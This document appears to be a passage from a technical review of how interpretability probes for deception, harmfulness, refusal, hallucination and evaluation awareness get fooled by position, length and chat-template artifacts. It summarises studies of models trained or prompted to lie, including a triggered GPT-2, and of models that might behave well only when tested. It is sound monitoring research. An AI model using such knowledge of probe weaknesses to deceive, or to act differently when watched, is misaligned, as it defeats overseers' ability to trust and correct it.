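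To expose the mistake, the researcher can give each request both with and without the preceding instructions:

| Request | Nothing before it | 150 tokens before it |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 9.4 | 1.9 |
| Harmless | 9.4 | 1.9 |

The values differ between the columns but not between the rows, so the latent responds to position alone. For a latent that tracks dangerous requests, the values would differ between the rows but not between the columns. If a latent responded to both, the values would differ between rows and between columns, and the sizes of those differences would show how much each one matters. The researcher should repeat the test with several unrelated preceding texts, because the content of any one of them might affect the latent. Measuring the rank correlation between the latent and distance on unrelated text takes less work and can be done first.

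Labelers can also test a feature's label on new examples. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) had Meta's Llama 3.3 70B write explanations from passages with high, middling and low activation. They then scored each explanation by how well it distinguished new active passages from inactive ones on similar subjects. This is harder than distinguishing them from random text, and it catches labels that describe only the general topic. It would catch the invented mistake only if the collection included dangerous requests far from the start of a text.

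### Chat-specific latents and the chat template

A similar problem arises when researchers compare a base model, trained only to continue text, with the chat model made from it. They hope to find the concepts that chat training added, such as a disposition to refuse. One tool for this is a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on both models at once. Each latent has a single value for a given token but a separate direction in each model. If its direction in the base model has almost zero length, the latent counts as chat-only.

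Minder and colleagues trained crosscoders on layer 13 of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The standard training method labeled 3,176 latents chat-only, but 67% of them were also present in the base model. These errors came from a penalty that shrinks directions to zero, which is unrelated to formatting. A method without that penalty labeled 134 latents chat-only, and only one of them was also present in the base model. However, 40% of these 134 latents, about 54, were active mainly on chat-template tokens.

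This may be because a base model has rarely seen these template tokens, so almost anything the chat model computes there will look new. Minder and colleagues had a similar problem with Llama models, whose base and chat versions started from very different vectors for some template tokens. They had to substitute ordinary tokens before they could compare the models.

A rough comparison comes from a crosscoder that other researchers had trained on the same Gemma models and layer, but without the chat template. Of its 16,384 latents, 265 (1.6%) were chat-only, compared with 4.3% for the crosscoder trained with the standard method and the template. Minder and colleagues suggest that the missing template may explain part of the difference, along with its smaller dictionary.

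Template tokens also affect the chat model's behaviour. Minder and colleagues replaced the chat model's layer-13 activations with the base model's at every token except template tokens. This shifted the chat model's predictions by a KL divergence (where 0 means identical predictions) of 0.239 over whole responses and 0.507 over tokens 2 to 10. Keeping the chat activations at template tokens alone restored at least as much of the chat model's behaviour as adding the more chat-specific half of 3,176 latents to the base activations. That half closed about 50% of the gap between the models over tokens 2 to 10.

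A latent that is active on a template token can still represent a concept, because that token's activation can hold information about the message before it. Changing the message while keeping the template fixed tests for this. Latent 20384, which Minder and colleagues associate with stereotypes, reached 47.9 on a message expressing dislike of French people and stayed at 0 on a question about building a bomb. Latent 2138, which they associate with questions about the model's own experiences, reached 57.1 on "When were you scared?" and 15.7 on "When are people scared?" The template was the same within each pair, so it can't explain these differences.

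Comparisons of base and chat models need to treat the first token separately. *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* reports that, in two model families, SAEs trained on one model reconstructed most of the other's activations well, but poorly reconstructed the fewer than 1% with unusually large values, such as those at BOS tokens. A latent that accounts for this mismatch could be mistaken for a feature that chat training added.

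### A real signal with the wrong name

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues argue that dense latents are not artifacts. Predicting the period at the end of a sentence depends on how far into the sentence the model is, so it is useful for the model to represent position at every token. To test whether dense latents come from the activations, they removed the dense latents' directions from the activations at layer 25 and trained a new autoencoder on what remained. It learned very few dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of other latents, the new autoencoder learned dense latents as before. On this view, the latent in the invented example reflects something the model does represent, and the only mistake is its label.

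The experiment is good evidence that the dense signals exist in the model's activations, but it is less specific about position because it removed every kind of dense latent together, at a much later layer than those where sentence and paragraph latents are common. The researchers also tested how the model responded to changes in its activations along other kinds of dense latent, but their evidence on position latents consists of correlations and examples. They could explain fewer than half of the dense latents, and they suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparser features. Even a real position signal may be spread over several latents, each mixing sentence and paragraph position.

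The same defence applies to token latents, since a model has to represent the current token. But Dooms and Wilhelm think these latents reflect the statistics of the training text more than anything interesting in the model. The two views are compatible, because the activation does contain the token's identity, and the token's frequency affects how many latents the autoencoder assigns to it.

A wrong label misleads researchers who check a probe by reading the labels of the latents that contribute most to its score. If the largest contribution comes from a latent that tracks distance from the start but is labeled "requests for dangerous information", they will take it as confirmation that the probe works, instead of subtracting that contribution and scoring the probe again.

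## Text length as a hidden signal

The last token of a 200-token text is at position 200, so anything that encodes that token's position also encodes the text's length. Researchers can recover length from activations quite easily. This matters for safety probes because prompts that make a model lie, and answers in which it makes things up, are often longer than the honest ones they are compared with.

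### Current length and remaining length

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LARFT*, had Qwen2.5-7B respond to 100 prompts that asked for between 128 and 512 words. They fitted a linear regression at each of the model's 28 layers to predict the length of each response. Predictions from the last token's activation correlated strongly with the true length as early as layer 2. Predictions from the first generated token's activation had almost no correlation with it in the shallow layers, but improved sharply around layer 10. Length can be predicted from the first token only if the model anticipates text it hasn't written yet, whereas at the last token it just has to register how much text it has processed.

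The first-token result is the weaker of the two. Every prompt specified a target length, so the regression may have recovered the requested number instead of a plan.

Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, avoided this problem by using ordinary tasks, such as school mathematics and trivia. They trained linear probes on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to predict the length of the response from the activation of the last prompt token. On these tasks, the average error was between 57% and 88% of the error from always guessing the median length. For Llama 3.1 8B on grade-school mathematics, they also tried to predict response length from the prompt's text alone:

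| Predictor | Average error in tokens |
|---|---|
| Median length for every prompt | 58.7 |
| Length of the prompt | 52.4 |
| Words in the prompt | 52.0 |
| Length and words together | 50.5 |
| Probe on the last prompt token | 42.3 |

The probe's error was 16.4 tokens lower than the median baseline's, and the error of a predictor using only the text was 8.2 lower, so half of the gain required no activations. No predictor could have reached zero error, because the model's responses to the same prompt vary in length. Merzouk and colleagues drew ten responses per prompt, and this variation alone implied an error of about 30 to 35 tokens.

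A probe on the last prompt token can pick up the length of an answer before the model has written any of it. If the deceptive answers in a dataset are longer than the honest ones, the probe could separate the two by length without detecting deception.

Length probes also have shortcuts. Merzouk and colleagues trained some probes on prompts that told the model to count up or down to a given number, which fixes the length of the response. On other datasets, these probes beat the median guess in only 2 of 28 cases, compared with 29 of 44 for probes trained on ordinary tasks, probably because a probe trained on counting can learn to read the number in the prompt. When Qwen3-4B wrote "Wait" in the middle of a solution, the predicted remaining length rose by 73 tokens on average. The model may have represented a longer remaining solution, or the probe may simply have put a large weight on that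 word.

### How length reaches a score

With last-token pooling, a probe can use the last token's position directly as a measure of text length. With mean pooling, the first token's very large activation makes up a smaller share of the average in a longer text, as the section on attention sinks showed. Ordinary position signals also change the average. If the component along some direction grows by 0.1 with each token, its average is about 1 over 20 tokens and about 10 over 200.

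Max pooling tends to give longer texts higher scores, even if no activation encodes position. Suppose a useless probe gives every token a random score, and every positive text has 100 tokens and every negative text has 10. In any pair of one positive and one negative text, each of the 110 tokens is equally likely to have the highest score, so the positive text scores higher 100 times out of 110, which gives the probe an AUROC of 0.91.

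Other detectors put the activations of all tokens into a matrix, with one row per token, and compute a statistic from the whole matrix. A longer text adds rows to the matrix, which usually changes the statistic. Attention weights also form a matrix with one row per token. Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura (2026), in *Self-Attention as Transport*, studied statistics of this matrix as detectors of hallucinations, which are fluent statements that are false or unsupported. Controlling for length lowered the AUROC by up to 0.28. Some signal remained, with AUROCs between 0.62 and 0.84 for the main group of statistics.

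### A deception score that depends on the number of tokens

Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, proposes a deception score that needs no labels. The idea is that a lying model represents both the truth and the lie, so its activations should spread over more directions than those of a model that is honest or merely mistaken. Nyoma puts a layer's activations into a matrix with one row per token and computes its singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, which measure how strongly the rows extend along successive perpendicular directions. The score, called residual rank, is the share that lies outside the eight strongest directions, averaged over layers:

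residual rank = 1 − (σ₁ + … + σ₈) / (σ₁ + σ₂ + σ₃ + …)

A matrix can't have more nonzero singular values than rows, so a text of eight tokens or fewer always scores 0. If the singular values are all equal, a longer text of *L* tokens scores 1 − 8/*L*, which is 0.33 for 12 tokens, 0.81 for 43 and 0.89 for 73. Real activations score much lower because a few directions dominate, but their scores also tend to rise with length.

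Nyoma asked three chat models factual questions, first plainly and then within a role-play that told them to give a false answer. The lie scored higher than the honest answer for every fact (18 of 18, 40 of 40 and 34 of 34). However, the role-play prompts were also longer. In a related experiment on capital cities, the lie prompts averaged 72.9 tokens and the honest ones 42.8.

To test whether length explained the result, Nyoma added repeated "Note:" tokens to the start of the honest prompts until they were as long as the lie prompts. This test used 20 geography facts and Qwen2.5-1.5B.

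| Honest prompts | Honest score | Lie score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 0.160 | 0.238 | 1.000 |
| Padded to equal length | 0.179 | 0.238 | 1.000 |

Padding closed 0.019 of the 0.078 gap, or about a quarter. Every lie still scored higher than every honest answer, so the AUROC stayed at 1.000. Nyoma concludes that the gap "is about deception, not length."

The test shows that adding just any tokens is not enough to produce the gap. But repeated filler is a poor match for role-play text, because residual rank depends on how varied the tokens' activations are. Suppose a 40-token prompt has equal-length activations, all at right angles to each other. Its score is 1 − 8/40 = 0.80. Adding 30 more tokens that are just as varied raises the score to 0.89. Adding 30 copies of a single new activation instead lowers it to 0.73, because the copies add only one singular value, about 5.5 times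 as large as the others. In a real model, repeated tokens have somewhat different activations because their positions and contexts differ. The padding did raise the honest score, but probably by less than the same number of tokens of ordinary prose would have.

A stronger control would keep the role-play and change only whether the answer is true. One prompt would place the model in a story where Paris is the capital of France, and the other in a story where Lyon is. The prompts would have the same number of tokens and nearly the same wording. The researcher would then score only the answer tokens, using answers of equal length. Since residual rank is zero for eight tokens or fewer, short answers would require a version of the measure that leaves out fewer than eight directions.

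Nyoma's closest comparison is a bluffing game in which the model had to invent a lie and make the user believe it. In the control, the model had to help a teammate by telling the truth. Nyoma describes these prompts as nearly matched in length, and the lie scored higher for all 24 facts on one model and all 11 on another. This is better evidence for the signature than the padding test, but the two prompts still give opposite instructions, so the score may reflect the instruction rather than the lie. Telling the model to conceal its lie raised the score further, but that prompt was longer, and Nyoma doesn't attribute the rise to concealment alone.

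Length may also have affected an earlier experiment with GPT-2. Nyoma trained one copy to answer correctly unless the prompt contained a trigger, and a second copy to always answer incorrectly. The first copy's triggered lies scored 0.165, while its honest answers scored 0.076 and the second copy's wrong answers scored 0.077. Nyoma attributes the higher score to a conflict between the lie and what the model knows. But the trigger also made the lie prompts longer, and a few extra tokens can raise the score of a short prompt substantially. With equal singular values, going from 12 tokens to 14 raises it from 0.33 to 0.43. Adding the trigger to the second copy's prompts would show how much of the difference comes from the trigger.

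Padding can also disrupt a linear probe. Nyoma trained probes to recognize lies in one model family and tested them on others. To make the activations comparable across models, Nyoma represented each one by its similarity to a fixed set of 48 prompts. A probe trained on Qwen had an AUROC of 0.96 on Phi-3, but when Nyoma padded the honest prompts, the AUROC fell to nearly 0, which means the probe almost always ranked honest and lying prompts in the wrong order. Transfer between Qwen and a third family, SmolLM2, remained at 0.87 to 0.90. The filler changed Phi-3's activations unusually strongly, so Nyoma could not tell whether the original probe had relied on length or the padding had created a new artifact.

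Another way to adjust for length is to divide by the largest possible rank. *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures* (2025) does this for effective rank, a related measure of how many directions the activations occupy, dividing it by the number of tokens or the number of coordinates, whichever is smaller. This corrects for the higher maximum in longer texts, but the effective rank of activations on real text need not grow in proportion to that maximum, so some dependence on length can remain.

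### Length in hallucination detection

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compares several hallucination detectors with simple measures of answer length. The answers came from Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on three question-answering datasets, and another language model judged whether they were correct. The table gives average AUROCs for prompts that included a few example answers. Semantic entropy measures how much the meanings of several sampled answers differ. Eigenscore and effective rank are computed from activations.

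| Detector | Llama | Mistral | Correlation with length (Llama, Mistral) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 | 0.44, 0.63 |
| Eigenscore | 0.747 | 0.694 | 0.83, 0.89 |
| Effective rank | 0.678 | 0.697 | 0.76, 0.80 |
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 | |
| Average length of several answers | 0.721 | 0.713 | |

Semantic entropy did better than either length measure on both models. Effective rank, the measure most similar to Nyoma's score, did no better than average length and correlated strongly with length.

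Some of the apparent success of these detectors comes from the labels. Many earlier studies judged whether an answer was correct with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words it shares, in order, with a reference answer, and they counted answers scoring below 0.3 as hallucinations. In one example from *The Illusion of Progress*, the question is when *Pride and Prejudice* was written. The reference answer is "1813", and the model gave the right year in a 12-word sentence. Only one of the 12 words matches, so precision is 1/12 and recall is 1. The combined score is 2/13, or 0.15, so the correct answer counts as a hallucination. With a one-word reference, every answer of six words or more counts as a hallucination, even if it is correct.

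A detector that tracks length will agree with labels that depend on length. Without example answers in the prompt, answer length alone had an AUROC of 0.934 for Mistral on one dataset with ROUGE labels, but only 0.634 when a language model judged correctness. The same change of labels lowered the AUROC of effective rank from 0.925 to 0.678. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) reports a similar bias, with the length baselines ranking last once a language model supplied the labels. How well length compares with other detectors thus depends partly on how the answers are labeled.

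Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, used human labels and directly measured the effect of length on an activation probe. Their probe detects claims that a source document doesn't support. A separate model processes the document, the question and the finished response, and the probe uses that model's activations, averaged over the response tokens. They trained the probe on 15,090 responses from the RAGTruth dataset and tested it on 2,700 others. The best version had an AUROC of 0.894, compared with 0.664 for length alone.

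They then sorted the test responses by length into ten equal groups and compared responses only within each group. The probe's AUROC fell only to 0.881, so length accounts for little of its success.

Even the 0.664 for length partly reflects the mix of tasks. Length had an AUROC of 0.712 for question answering, but 0.515 for summaries and 0.482 for descriptions of structured data, both close to chance. Hallucination rates in the three tasks ranged from 17.8% to 64.3%, so a signal that identifies the task can rank responses fairly well in the combined data. The probe benefited from this too. Its score averaged 0.859 within tasks and 0.857 within generating models, both lower than its score on the combined data. Rathmayr and colleagues note that they have not isolated other correlates.

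Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, found no usable signal on the same benchmark. All 22 of their detectors, including supervised probes, had AUROCs between 0.43 and 0.57. But they used only 500 RAGTruth responses, four-fifths of them for training. Rathmayr and colleagues had far more training data and found that their probe memorized it unless they limited its capacity. These differences may explain the disagreement.

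Testing a probe on responses of similar length is more informative than comparing its score with the score from length alone. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.511 to 0.610 for length, more than 0.34 below those of its probes, and concludes that this rules out length shortcuts. The gap shows that length can't account for most of the probes' success, but the probes could still be combining length with other evidence.

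A single average can also hide weaker performance at some text lengths. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) divided outputs into four groups by length, and its activation-based detector had an AUROC of at least 0.955 in each. In the longest tenth of outputs, the AUROC was 0.865, but this figure is very uncertain because it is based on only 31 examples.

### When length is a consequence of the concept

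Longer answers can contain more hallucinations because they make more claims. RAGTruth labels a response as hallucinated if any part of it is unsupported, so length can be linked to the label even without a quirk of data collection. For example, if each claim independently has a 5% chance of being unsupported, a response with 4 claims has a 19% chance of containing at least one unsupported claim, and a response with 20 claims has a 64% chance.

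Links of this size occur in real data. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), the hallucination rate for one model rose from 27% in the shortest fifth of responses to 85% in the longest. *HalluCXR* (2026) tested models that interpret chest X-rays. A classifier that used only response length had an AUROC of 0.843, and adding the model's confidence, the type of question and the type of case raised it only to 0.858. But for narrow questions with short answers, length had an AUROC of 0.449, slightly worse than chance. A length signal that works for full reports can therefore be useless for narrow questions about the same images.

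Controlling for correctness helps to distinguish a signal that tracks length from one that tracks errors. Gabriel and Wang (2026) did this in *The First Token Knows* for a detector that uses the model's confidence in the first word of its answer. Confidence was lower for longer answers, with correlations between −0.11 and −0.25. On one dataset of factual questions, the correlation nearly disappeared after they controlled for correctness, shrinking from −0.16 to −0.02 for Llama, because wrong answers were both longer and less confident. On another dataset, a correlation of about −0.18 remained for two of the three models, so correctness did not fully explain the relationship between confidence and length there.

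Length is a shortcut when its link with the label comes from how the researcher built the dataset. The role-play prompts in Nyoma's experiments were longer because of how Nyoma wrote them, and a model that lies on its own initiative may do so in reply to a short question. Length can also be linked to the behaviour itself, either because the behaviour changes how much the model writes or because writing more creates more chances for it to occur. In that case, a detector can reasonably use length to decide which answers a person should check.

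A stronger claim, such as that a probe detects whether a model knows its answer is false, needs evidence beyond length even when length really is linked to lying. A probe that relies on length could flag a long honest answer and miss a short lie. The AUROC among texts of similar length is the better measure for that claim, but it may understate how useful the probe is for flagging answers because it excludes what length legitimately contributes.

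## Chat-template tokens in harmfulness and refusal probes

Even when comparing texts of equal length, researchers must choose which token a probe reads. For chat models, they usually pick one near the end of the prompt, which is often part of the chat template rather than the user's text. Research published in 2025 found that whether a model refuses a request depends heavily on these template tokens. It also found that a probe may measure harmfulness at one token and refusal a few tokens later.

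### One exchange, token by token

Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, show how Meta's Llama 3 splits a prompt into tokens. One of their examples is the request "Describe the different types of green tea." With the template around it, the model receives 20 tokens and then writes its answer:

| Position | Token | Use in probes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | BOS marker | Usually left out |
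| 2–5 | Marker that opens a role label, "user", marker that closes the label, double line break | None, because they precede the request |
| 6–14 | "Des", "ri", "be", "the", "different", "types", "of", "green", "tea" | Part of averages over the request |
| 15 | "." | Last instruction token |
| 16 | End-of-turn marker | Read by some probes |
| 17–19 | Marker that opens a role label, "assistant", marker that closes the label | Candidates in searches over the template |
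| 20 | Double line break | Last input token, the conventional choice |
| 21 onward | The answer, then another end-of-turn marker | Read by probes of responses |

Positions 17 to 20 open the assistant's turn. These four tokens and the end-of-turn marker before them are the post-instruction tokens. *COSMIC* (2025), a method for finding refusal directions, takes candidate directions from the last five post-instruction tokens at every layer. This example has only five, so all of them are used.

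Similar names can refer to different token positions. In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026), "t_post" is the end-of-turn marker (position 16 here), while "t_post-inst" in other work is the last input token (position 20). Two papers' results for the "post-instruction" activation can therefore seem to conflict when they come from different tokens.

### Why template tokens collect information about the request

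Role markers have the same starting vectors in every prompt, which fits the description in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) of these markers as structural delimiters that carry no meaning of their own. In later layers, however, attention heads copy information from earlier tokens into the markers' activations. Position 20 can attend to the whole request, but positions 1 to 5 come before it, so their activations are the same whatever the user asks.

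For two requests A and B, the activations of the same template token differ by

h_A − h_B = (what the layers added for A) − (what the layers added for B)

The starting vector cancels. Any difference must come from what precedes the token or, if the requests have different lengths, from its position.

The model computes the first word of its answer from the last input token's activation, so by the final layer that activation has to favour "Sorry" over "Sure" or the reverse. At positions 16 to 19, the software supplies the next token regardless of what the model predicts, so the activations there can hold intermediate results that the model can use at position 20.

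### Where the refusal decision gets its information

Leong and colleagues tested whether models use the template tokens this way when they refuse. They studied six chat models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama and Mistral families. They paired harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, with harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. The two requests in a pair had the same number of tokens, so length can't explain the differences they found. Because each model splits text differently, they built separate pairs for each model.

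They first measured attention from the last input token. For each head, they summed the attention to the request and to the template tokens after it, then compared these sums between harmful and harmless prompts. In all six models, the largest shifts on harmful prompts were mostly from the request to the template. One head in layer 17 of Llama-3-8B attended mostly to "tea" in the harmless example and to "assistant" in a harmful one of the same length.

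Attention weights do not show what information a head passes on, so the second experiment changed that information. Leong and colleagues ran a harmful request but replaced some of its value vectors (the vectors that heads average) with those from its harmless partner, either at the request tokens or at the template tokens. They then measured how far this moved the last token's score *m* toward the harmless level:

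share of the gap closed = (m after replacement − m harmful) / (m harmless − m harmful)

The score came from a difference-of-means probe on the final layer, which separated harmful from harmless requests with 98.7% accuracy in cross-validation.

Replacing the template tokens' vectors in a few important heads closed a substantial part of the gap. Replacing the request's vectors had little effect, and in most models it closed far less of the gap even when applied to many more heads.

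Leong and colleagues replaced the request's value vectors but left the template tokens unchanged, so those tokens still carried information from the harmful request. Information about the request first reaches the template tokens, and the last token then gets it mainly from them rather than directly from the request. The experiment covers only this second step, so it does not show that the request matters less than the template.

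The probe's labels mark whether a request is harmful, but Leong and colleagues interpret its score as the model's tendency to comply. Chat models refuse most plainly harmful requests, so a probe trained on these pairs could detect harmfulness, the upcoming refusal or a difference in style between JailbreakBench and Alpaca. The 98.7% figure is consistent with all three, because the cross-validation used the same two collections throughout.

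Some evidence suggests that the signal isn't tied to the template tokens. In Llama-3-8B, probes trained on template tokens at layer 14 also distinguished harmful from harmless responses fairly well when applied to the first 50 response tokens, where the wording varies. Leong and colleagues caution that other safety-trained models may depend less on the template.

### Harmfulness at one token, refusal at another

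To separate harmfulness from refusal, a researcher needs requests where one occurs without the other. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) used harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless requests that it refused. They form a crossed design with the usual refused harmful requests and accepted harmless ones.

The study started from the observation that chat models refused harmful requests much less often when the template tokens after the request were missing. The last instruction token and the last input token can both attend to the entire request, so something relevant to refusal seemed to happen between them.

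In Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2, Zhao and colleagues computed the center of the refused harmful requests and the center of the accepted harmless ones, separately at each of the two tokens. They then checked which center the other requests were closer to:

| Request | Model's reply | Closer center at the last instruction token | Closer center at the last input token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Accepted | Refused harmful | Accepted harmless |
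| Harmless | Refused | Accepted harmless | Refused harmful |

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* found that activations at the last instruction token grouped by harmfulness, while those at the last input token grouped by whether the model was about to refuse. The paper also examined neighbouring positions, including every template token after the request, but only activations at the last instruction token grouped both kinds of request by harmfulness in all the models.

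Another possible explanation for the second column of results is that the model misclassified these requests, for instance accepting a harmful one because it classified it as harmless. The activations at the last input token would then still represent the model's assessment of harmfulness, but that assessment would be wrong.

Zhao and colleagues tested this by changing activations. They derived a harmfulness direction from the last instruction token and a refusal direction from the last input token. Adding either one to the activations made models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone could not tell the directions apart. They therefore appended a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the results with one harmless and one harmful request:

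| Request | Unchanged | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a cake | "No" | "Certainly" (direction added) | "No" (direction added) |
| A harmful request | "Certainly" | "No" (direction subtracted) | "No" (direction added) |

The first row is more informative than the second. If the refusal direction represented a judgment that the request was harmful, adding it should have changed the answer about the cake to "Certainly". In the second row, both changes lead to "No", which is the answer for a harmless request but also a typical word of refusal.

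The name "refusal direction" may overstate what the direction represents. In a discussion under an online summary of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader pointed out that answering "No" to a question isn't the same as declining to answer it. The researchers replied that the name mainly describes what the direction does, and that the direction may simply elicit words associated with refusing. That fits its location at the last input token, where the model computes the first word of its reply.

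For Llama 2, the harmfulness and refusal directions had a cosine of only about 0.1. This low cosine is weaker evidence than the question about harm, because the directions come from different tokens as well as different concepts. Noël's directions for a single contrast had a cosine of 0.37 when only the wording changed. A fairer comparison would compute both directions at the same token.

A later method, *HARC* (2026), builds on this separation by fine-tuning models so that the harmfulness and refusal directions work together at both prompt and response tokens.

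These results affect what can be concluded from a probe on the last input token. If the model refuses every harmful training example and accepts every harmless one, the probe can reach a perfect score by predicting refusal. In deployment, it could then miss harmful requests that the model is about to answer, which are the ones a monitor needs to catch. Refusal is a semantic confound here, and it is easy to mistake for harmfulness because a probe can readily detect it at the template tokens.

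### A fixed token after a varying text

A template token makes a good reading point because it is the same in every example, so both classes start from the same vector. At the last instruction token, the starting vector can differ between the classes. In the pair of prompts that Leong and colleagues print, both requests have ten tokens and both prompts have a double line break at position 20, but the harmless request ends in a period and the harmful one ends in the word "software". If 90% of harmless requests and 10% of harmful ones ended in a period, a detector that looked only for the period would have an AUROC of 0.90.

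Reading activations at a fixed token removes that token's identity as a confound, but attention can still carry in differences from the preceding text. If heads copy information about the final period into position 20, a difference of means there again contains the (p₁ − p₀)·*v* term from the earlier algebra, where *v* is now the direction that encodes the punctuation. The same holds for length, the number of turns, the system message and the style of the source.

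If Zhao and colleagues' accepted and refused harmful requests came from the same collections, a shared style could explain why they grouped together at the last instruction token, but not why they separated at the last input token. The refusal result is therefore less vulnerable to this kind of artifact than the harmfulness result. The question about harm independently supports the harmfulness result, since steering along a direction that tracked only punctuation should not change the answer about the cake. But a single direction can combine harmfulness and punctuation, so steering may work because of the harmfulness component while a probe built from the same direction still responds to the period.

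Probes that read every token can still be affected by differences between data sources. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained probes for 55 kinds of harm on all the tokens of each prompt in Llama 3.1 8B. Each probe had ten harmful prompts, with ten Alpaca instructions as the safe baseline. Accuracy averaged 0.90 on test data from the same collections, but fell to 0.65 when the harmful prompts came from a different test set and the harmless ones were school mathematics problems.

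Shah and colleagues looked for the words that triggered the probes most. Some were relevant, such as "terrorism" for weapons, but "the" scored 0.94 on both the weapons and data-theft probes, and "Halifax" and "Fairfield" were also near the top of both lists. The probes had evidently learned patterns other than harm. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo* similarly warns that AUROC on familiar data can mislead because a linear direction can use lexical or structural cues instead of meaning.

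The choice of token also affects robustness. *Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) found that probes reading only the final token lost accuracy in three models when the wording around a request changed.

Later training can also change what a template token holds. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) trained three small chat models to imitate larger ones on harmless instructions, once with the chat template and once with plain text, and always tested the results with the template. Gemma 2 2B's rate of complying with harmful requests on one benchmark rose from 16.0% to 51.4% after training with the template, but only to 19.2% after training on plain text.

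Training with the template also moved the refusal direction away from that of the original model and made it worse at separating harmful from harmless prompts. Training on plain text largely preserved both the direction and its ability to separate the prompts. A refusal probe built for the original model may therefore need retraining even if the new training data had nothing to do with safety. Training on plain text still raised Llama 3.2 3B's compliance on another benchmark from 12.2% to 29.8%, compared with 39.8% with the template.

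### Errors that create a false signal

An error in applying the template creates a false signal when it affects one class more than the other, which can easily happen when the classes come from different files or programs. If the error affects every prompt equally, it often does little harm. *Know When To Fold 'Em* (2026), which describes a system that checks a model's outputs during generation, warns that malformed prompts and wrong role tokens can produce spurious rejections. A probe on the same activations has the same weakness.

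The most damaging error is to apply the chat template to only one class. For example, a researcher might take harmful requests from chat logs, which include the template tokens, and harmless requests from a plain text file. The last token is then a line break in one class and a word or period in the other, so a probe can separate the classes perfectly from the token embeddings, before the model's first layer.

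A doubled BOS token is harder to notice. It can occur when the template writes a BOS token into the text and the tokenizer adds another. In models such as Llama, position affects the attention scores but not the vectors that heads average. The second BOS token can attend only to itself and the first, and their vectors are identical, so any weighted average of them is that same vector. The second token therefore has the same activation as the first at every layer, including the massive values.

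Excluding the first token from an average is then not enough, because the identical second token is still included. That extra token's massive values separate the classes if only one class has it, and make the average depend on length again if both do.

Omitting the opening of the assistant's turn changes which token a probe reads. A setting in the common Hugging Face software controls whether the template ends with this opening, and *DUET* (2026) reports switching it on for every prompt. Without it, the example prompt ends at position 16, and a probe meant for position 20 reads the end-of-turn marker. The probe then no longer measures the intended state, even if the mistake affects both classes. Zhao and colleagues' observation about missing template tokens suggests that the model may also be less likely to refuse at that point.

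Some models write their reasoning between thinking tags before they answer, and these tags can remain in the prompt when reasoning is off. *Lend Me Your Eyes* (2026) shows that the template for Alibaba's Qwen3 models then inserts an empty thinking block, so the last input token is the line break after it. If a researcher collects one class with thinking on and the other with thinking off, the last token follows an empty block in only one class. The last five tokens also differ, because with an empty block they no longer include the marker that ends the user's turn.

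Some differences come from the templates' defaults, even when the templates are used correctly. According to *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), Dream-7B's template inserts a system message calling the model a helpful assistant, while LLaDA-8B's inserts none. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* gave the Llama and Qwen models a long system message about being helpful and safe, but gave Gemma none because its template has no place for one. A difference between probes on these models could come from the system message instead of the model.

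The chat template of *Apertus 1.5* (2026) always writes a system block, leaving it empty when there is no system message, to prevent users from placing their own text there. As a result, prompts with and without a system message have the same structural markers.

The last instruction token can be hard to find when the template uses ordinary characters. *Apertus 1.5* drops plain brackets around tool results because brackets merge with neighbouring characters into hundreds of different tokens. A similar merge at the end of a request could produce a token that contains parts of both the request and the template. *Lend Me Your Eyes* avoids this by tokenizing the request and the template separately before joining them.

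A probe on the starting vectors is a quick check for several of these errors. In a model without position vectors, prompts that end in the same template token all have the same starting vector at that position, so the AUROC must be exactly 0.5. A higher value means the prompts end differently. The check can't detect a doubled BOS token or an unwanted system message, because neither changes the last token. Comparing the full list of template tokens in one prompt from each class would reveal both.

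## Evaluation-awareness probes and the layout of benchmarks

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. A model with this ability could behave well in safety tests and differently once people rely on it. Asking a model whether a prompt looks like a test gives it a hint, so some researchers probe its activations for the distinction instead. These probes can fail like the one in the first section's invented example, which responded only to layout.

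### The original probe

In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 80 layers. They tried six training sets and used one for most later experiments. That set has 203 questions about the model's own situation, such as whether it knows it is being evaluated. Each question appears once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". The probe direction is the normalized difference between the average activations at the two kinds of answer token.

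To score a new prompt, Nguyen and colleagues used a different pooling rule, projecting every token's activation onto the direction and averaging the results. They tested the probe mainly on 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), each labeled as testing or deployment. The best layer, layer 23, had an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.517 for random directions, 0.584 for prompt length and 0.598 for the number of special characters. They conclude that the probe learned meaningful features of evaluation, not spurious correlations.

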